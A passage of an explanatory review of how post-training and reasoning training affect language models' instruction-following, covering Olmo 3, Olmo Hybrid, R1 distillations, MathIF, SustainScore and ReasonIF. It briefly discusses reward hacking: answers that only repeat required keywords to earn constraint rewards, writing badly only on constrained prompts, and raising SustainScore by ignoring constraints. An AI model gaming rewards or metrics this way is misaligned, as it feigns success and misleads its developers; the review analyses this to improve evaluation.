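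The loss on IFEval did not last through reinforcement learning. The team trained the 7B Think model for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from two starting points, and it scored about the same on IFEval whether it started after SFT (82.8) or after DPO (82.3). Averaged over ten tests, starting after DPO was better by 2.2 points. Pyatkin and colleagues had found a 4-point advantage on IFEval for starting from DPO, but they used Tülu 3, where DPO had already improved the model's handling of constraints. Both comparisons rest on single training runs.

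### How mixed rewards protected chat quality

Pyatkin and colleagues found with Tülu 3 that rewarding a model only for meeting constraints can make its other answers worse. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained the 7B Think model on constraint prompts alone. Its IFEval score rose while its AlpacaEval score fell. When they mixed those prompts with mathematics, programming and general chat, the IFEval score reached a similar level and the AlpacaEval score stayed high.

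Each type of prompt in the mix has its own reward. For a constraint prompt, a program gives 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. For a chat prompt, Qwen3 32B scores the answer's quality from 0 to 1. An answer that only repeats the required keywords would earn a reward of 1 on a constraint prompt. But the same model trains on all the prompts, so if it began to write that way in general, it would lose reward on the chat prompts.

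This is a weaker safeguard than having a judge rate the quality of answers to the constrained prompts in IFEval or IFBench, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. A model could learn to write well in ordinary chat but badly whenever a prompt contains constraints. AlpacaEval would miss this, since few of its requests have any.

The protection was also incomplete in the longer runs. The table compares AlpacaEval win rates before and after the final stage. GPT-4.1 was the judge, so the figures aren't comparable with those for Tülu 3.

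| Model | AlpacaEval after DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Think 32B | 78.6 | 74.2, then 69.1 |
| Instruct 32B | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The 32B Think model lost more as training went on, while its IFBench score doubled. This looks like a milder form of the familiar trade-off. The 32B Instruct model lost 10 points although its IFBench score rose by only 3, so something else in its training probably caused the loss. Its competition mathematics scores roughly doubled during the same stage, and a style that suits long calculations may be less pleasant to read in a chat.

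Models trained on a single kind of prompt earned higher rewards during training than the mixed model did on that kind, but they did not score better on the tests. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that mixing makes a model less likely to exploit the reward. The mixed model also saw fewer prompts of each kind per step, which would lower its training rewards in any case.

### The same recipe on another base

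In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment by keeping most of the recipe and changing the base model. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use only a limited window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. The two 7B models had largely the same pretraining data, but Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 on a test of general knowledge after about half as many tokens.

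Merrill and colleagues then applied Olmo 3's Think SFT, Instruct SFT and Instruct DPO. The data for Instruct SFT and Instruct DPO were identical, and the data for Think SFT had some added examples of tool use.

| Stage | IFEval, Olmo 3 | IFEval, Olmo Hybrid | IFBench, Olmo 3 | IFBench, Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 77.9 | 80.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Instruct SFT | 81.7 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 |
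| Instruct DPO | 82.0 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Olmo Hybrid leads on IFBench at all three stages, but each checkpoint was trained from the one before, so the three leads are not independent evidence. The two models received the same post-training but differed much more in other abilities than in following constraints. After DPO, Olmo Hybrid scored 13 points higher on AlpacaEval, 12 points lower on a set of reasoning tasks and 13 points lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

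The change of base was small, however, because both models were trained on nearly the same text. They are more alike than, say, Llama and Qwen models, so this experiment can't show how well the recipe would transfer to those. The scores also depended on the software that runs the model, dropping sharply until the team turned off two of its speed optimizations. Merrill and colleagues had not yet applied reinforcement learning, the stage in which Olmo 3's two branches diverged most.

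## Reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Most reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 follow constraints less well than the ordinary assistants from the same families. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, meets 83.5 percent of the individual constraints in IFEval, while a reasoning model with the same base meets 69.9 percent. But QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on Qwen2.5, scores slightly higher than Alibaba's ordinary assistant. Whether the training also covered constraints seems to matter more than reasoning itself.

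### Learning from worked solutions

Developers have two main ways to teach a model to reason at length. One is RLVR on problems with known answers, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning. The other is distillation, in which a smaller model learns through SFT to reproduce a stronger reasoning model's solutions to many problems. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, using solutions from its large model R1. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) lists them as trained by SFT alone, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning.

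Each worked solution contains the reasoning, set off by markers, and then the answer. If the reasoning has 5,000 tokens, the answer has 300, and the SFT loss averages over all of them, the reasoning gets 94 percent of the weight. If the problem is an ordinary mathematics question, neither part teaches the model to keep a summary under 100 words.

### Pairs with the same base

A name like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B doesn't show which Qwen model DeepSeek started from. According to *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the 1.5B and 7B versions come from Qwen2.5-Math, a branch specialized for mathematics. Comparing them with the ordinary Qwen2.5 assistants therefore mixes the effect of reasoning training with that of a different base. The three pairs below do share a base. The scores by constraint come from *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*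 (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The other scores come from *RAIN-Merging* and all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 541, so they are apparently the share of prompts with every constraint met.

| Base model | Instruct, by constraint | R1 distillation, by constraint | Instruct, by prompt | R1 distillation, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.7 | 82.8 | 79.9 | 71.3 |
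| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.4 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

The distilled model scores lower in every pair, though the 2-point prompt-level gap at 32B could be due to chance. The distilled models did not go through Meta's or Alibaba's assistant training, so their lower scores may only mean that they learned less about following constraints, rather than that reasoning training damaged a skill they already had.

Scores for these models are hard to combine across studies. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.9 percent for the 7B distillation on IFEval, while Qi and colleagues report 71.6 percent, even though both studies counted single constraints. The teams may have treated the reasoning text differently when they scored the answers.

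Some reasoning models do start from a finished assistant, and for those the loss is real. Fu and colleagues tested three of them against the assistants they came from, using strict scoring by prompt:

| Finished assistant | IFEval | Reasoning model trained from it | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
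| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

FollowBench scores also fell, by 9 to 13 points. But part of the loss may come from training on little besides mathematics and code. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that further SFT on narrow tasks often lowers IFEval scores even when the answers contain no long reasoning.

QwQ-32B, which Alibaba describes as built on Qwen2.5-32B, is the exception. In Qi and colleagues' test, it met 90.7 percent of IFEval's constraints, against 87.4 percent for the ordinary assistant. That lead is near the limit of what the test can detect, but QwQ is clearly ahead of the R1 distillation. According to VentureBeat, QwQ's reinforcement learning first rewarded correct mathematics and working code, and a second phase using general reward models and rule-based checks improved instruction following. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B,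 also from the Qwen2.5 family, had reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics alone and met 52.8 percent of the constraints.

### A controlled test on mathematics problems

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to measure how well models follow constraints while reasoning. It has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school exercises to competition questions, each with one, two or three constraints that a program can check. The 15 types of constraint resemble IFEval's and include word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas and a fixed closing phrase. Hard accuracy is the share of answers that meet every constraint, whether or not the mathematics is right. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at 50.7 percent. QwQ scored 40.2 percent and the 32B distillation from R1 scored 42.6 percent, so QwQ's advantage on IFEval did not carry over to MathIF.

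The team then trained several base models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT they used 18,000 solutions by QwQ, keeping only correct ones with at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. In one version the model also received an extra reward of 0.1 for using the special markers around its reasoning. The last column averages five mathematics tests.

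| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Hard accuracy | Single constraints met | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 33.13 | 13.59 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 7.86 | 21.03 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 21.07 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48 | 27.26 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 14.52 | 32.50 | 24.80 |

The number of fully compliant answers fell from 67 to 33 after SFT and to 44 after reinforcement learning alone. With the format reward it was 61, too close to 67 to count as a loss. The format reward doesn't check any of the user's constraints, but it may have helped by separating the reasoning clearly from the answer. The model also improved less in mathematics with this reward, so it may have changed less overall.

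This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of released models, but its result is clear for only one base model. On three others, hard accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than about 2 points, so each drop could be chance. Those models started at around 10 percent, so their scores had little room to fall. The experiment also lacks a version trained on short solutions to the same problems, so it can't separate the effect of long reasoning from that of training only on mathematics.

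Fu and colleagues also argue that models tend to sacrifice one goal for the other, because few answers are both correct and compliant. But few answers would be both even if the two abilities were unrelated. When Huang and colleagues ran MathIF, the 7B distillation met every constraint in 25.9 percent of answers and solved 53.8 percent of the problems. If the two were independent, 13.9 percent of answers would succeed at both, and 12.6 percent did. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the expected figure was 20.0 percent and the actual one 19.8 percent. A mild trade-off could still exist, since hard problems should make both kinds of failure more common at once, which would offset its effect on these figures.

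There is more direct evidence that constraints make it harder for models to solve math problems. Adding them reduced the share of problems the 8B Llama distillation solved from 59.8 to 36.4 percent, while QwQ's share fell by only 2 percentage points.

### Longer reasoning and repeated constraints

In three models that Fu and colleagues examined, answers with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. This pattern alone doesn't show that longer reasoning was the cause, because harder problems require longer reasoning and may also make constraints harder to follow. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73 percent of the easiest problems and 18 percent of the hardest.

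Two experiments changed the length directly. In the first, the researchers made the 1.5B distillation keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On the same set of easy problems, the share of single constraints it met fell steadily as they did this more often. In the second, they gave the model further reinforcement learning with a cap on response length. Hard accuracy was 19.0 percent with a cap of about 1,000 tokens and 14.3 percent with a cap of 8,000, while the mathematics average was 28.7 with the shorter cap and 39.8 with the longer one. The difference in hard accuracy is 20 prompts out of 420, and each cap was tested in a single training run.

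Li and colleagues tested the effect without retraining the models. They asked ordinary assistants and reasoning models to reason step by step before answering, and 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval. Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 percent. The team read the answers and found that reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual demands, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful remark that broke a rule. For example, a news summary might include a good table but exceed its 100-word limit. With a classifier trained to choose when the model should reason, Llama 3 8B recovered to 69.7 percent, still below its score without reasoning.

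Earlier training in long reasoning did not prevent the loss. Two R1 distillations were among the models that did worse, and the 7B version fell from 30.9 to 25.1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, scoring 90.6 without its reasoning mode and 90.2 with it. By 2026 the effect had reversed for at least one model. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate on ComplexIF by 15 points.

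Fu and colleagues also tried inserting "Wait" and repeating the constraint after the model's reasoning, before it wrote its answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. The 1.5B distillation gained 4.5 points in hard accuracy and lost 9 in problems solved. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B did worst, meeting barely more single constraints while its share of solved problems fell from 51.9 to 30.0 percent. A reminder can evidently help models follow constraints, but the accompanying drop in problems solved varies a great deal between models.

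### Constraints the model had already met

A constraint can also make a model fail a task it would otherwise have solved. To measure this, Qi and colleagues collected tasks that a model solved with no constraints. They derived constraints from its correct answer, much as the same group had done to build the Crab dataset. If the solution had 20 sentences and didn't contain the word "metal", the new prompt might ask for at least 18 sentences and forbid "metal". They added one constraint each on length, keywords, method, style and structure, and had the model try again.

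$$\text{SustainScore} = \frac{\text{tasks solved both without and with the constraints}}{\text{tasks solved without them}}$$

A perfect score would be 100 percent, since the model has already produced an answer that fits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models in the main comparison, averaged 91.4 percent. In one failure, it correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

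| Model | Mathematics | Questions combining several facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 | 70.8 |
| Its R1 counterpart | 75.2 | 58.4 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 92.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 75.0 |
| Its R1 counterpart | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 | 82.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.6 | 74.1 | 50.0 | 71.5 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning makes models more fragile under constraints, while reinforcement learning makes them more robust. They base this on mathematics alone, where the distilled Llama model does look fragile. In programming, both distilled models are much more robust than the ordinary assistants, and on average they do about as well or better.

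SustainScore also overstates the harm from constraints. When the researchers reworded the mathematics problems to the same length without adding constraints, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 92.6 percent of those it had solved before, so more than half of its 13-point loss appears without any constraint. The model probably solved some of the original problems by luck and would have failed them after any change to the prompt.

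A model can get a high SustainScore by ignoring the constraints, because the score depends only on whether it solved the task. That might explain why Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8 in mathematics despite its low IFEval score. Models that try to comply solve fewer tasks, though. In a separate test with required keywords, eight models met over 94 percent of the constraints on average but kept only 84 percent of their correct solutions.

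The two studies of attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next, examined different failures. Li and colleagues studied broken constraints and found less attention to the constraints in answers written after reasoning. Qi and colleagues studied wrong solutions and found more attention to the constraints in solutions that failed. Both findings could hold, since too little attention could lead to broken constraints and too much could lead to wrong solutions. Neither study changed the attention to see whether the answers changed with it.

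### Distance from the instruction or training that ignores it

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning weakens a constraint's influence on the answer by putting more text between them. Another explanation is that reasoning models learn from solutions and rewards that have nothing to do with constraints. If the added text were the main problem, a model should follow instructions about the reasoning itself, which begins right after the prompt.

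*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 questions, each with one instruction, such as to write in French, in capital letters or without commas. The instruction applied to the reasoning in one version and to an explanation in the main response in the other. On average, six models, including the 14B Qwen distillation, complied in 15.6 percent of cases when the instruction applied to the reasoning and 57.3 percent when it applied to the response. None of them ever reasoned in capital letters. Distance from the instruction can hardly explain a failure in the first sentence of the reasoning. Kwon and colleagues suggest that developers reward the final answer and pay little attention to how the model reaches it.

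They also found that models followed instructions about their reasoning less often on harder sets of questions, even after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This is another reason to doubt that length alone explains the failures, though the correlations are based on only five sets of questions per model.

Training on the neglected instructions helps a great deal. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, had Qwen3-32B write its reasoning until it first broke the instruction. An editor, which could be a program or another model, replaced the text at that point, usually just a token or two, and the model continued from there. The main loss covers only the replaced text:

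$$\ell = -\log \pi(y^* \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and everything up to the mistake, $y^*$ is the correction, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. A penalty keeps the rest of the reasoning close to the original model's. Every row of the table except the first gives averages over three training runs.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | ReasonIF | New types of reasoning instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
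|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the whole corrected text | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections only, fixed data | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrections only, new data during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fourth rows use the same texts, so the 47-point difference on ReasonIF comes from where the training applies its loss. In ordinary SFT, the few decisive tokens have little influence because there are thousands of others. Collecting new mistakes during training gave the best score on familiar instructions but did much worse than the fixed data on new ones. These results concern instructions about the reasoning, and the training may help less with instructions about the answer, such as a word limit.

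The closest evidence on answer constraints comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who trained Llama and Qwen base models to reason and rewarded them for meeting constraints. These models scored higher on IFBench than assistants given the same kind of reward, though reasoning was not the only difference between the two groups. Olmo 3 Think, which was also rewarded for meeting constraints, scored well above its non-reasoning counterpart on IFBench. These models reason at length and still follow unfamiliar constraints fairly well, which would be hard to explain if the distance between the constraint and the answer were the main cause of failure. Missing constraint training better explains why the distilled models are weak, although the gains from repeating a constraint suggest that distance matters too.

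Huang and colleagues recovered part of the missing instruction-following skill without further training. They took the difference between an Instruct model's weights and its base model's and added a scaled version of it to the reasoning model. Before adding it, they removed the parts that would disturb the markers around the reasoning, and they gave more weight to the parts of the network that respond to instructions. This raised the Llama distillation's IFEval score from 58.4 to 63.8, about halfway to the score of Meta's assistant. They had tuned the method on 365 examples made from IFEval, so that gain may be inflated. On MathIF, the 7B Qwen distillation's hard accuracy rose from 25.9 to 35.1 percent and it solved as many problems as before, so a model can get better at following constraints without getting worse at mathematics.
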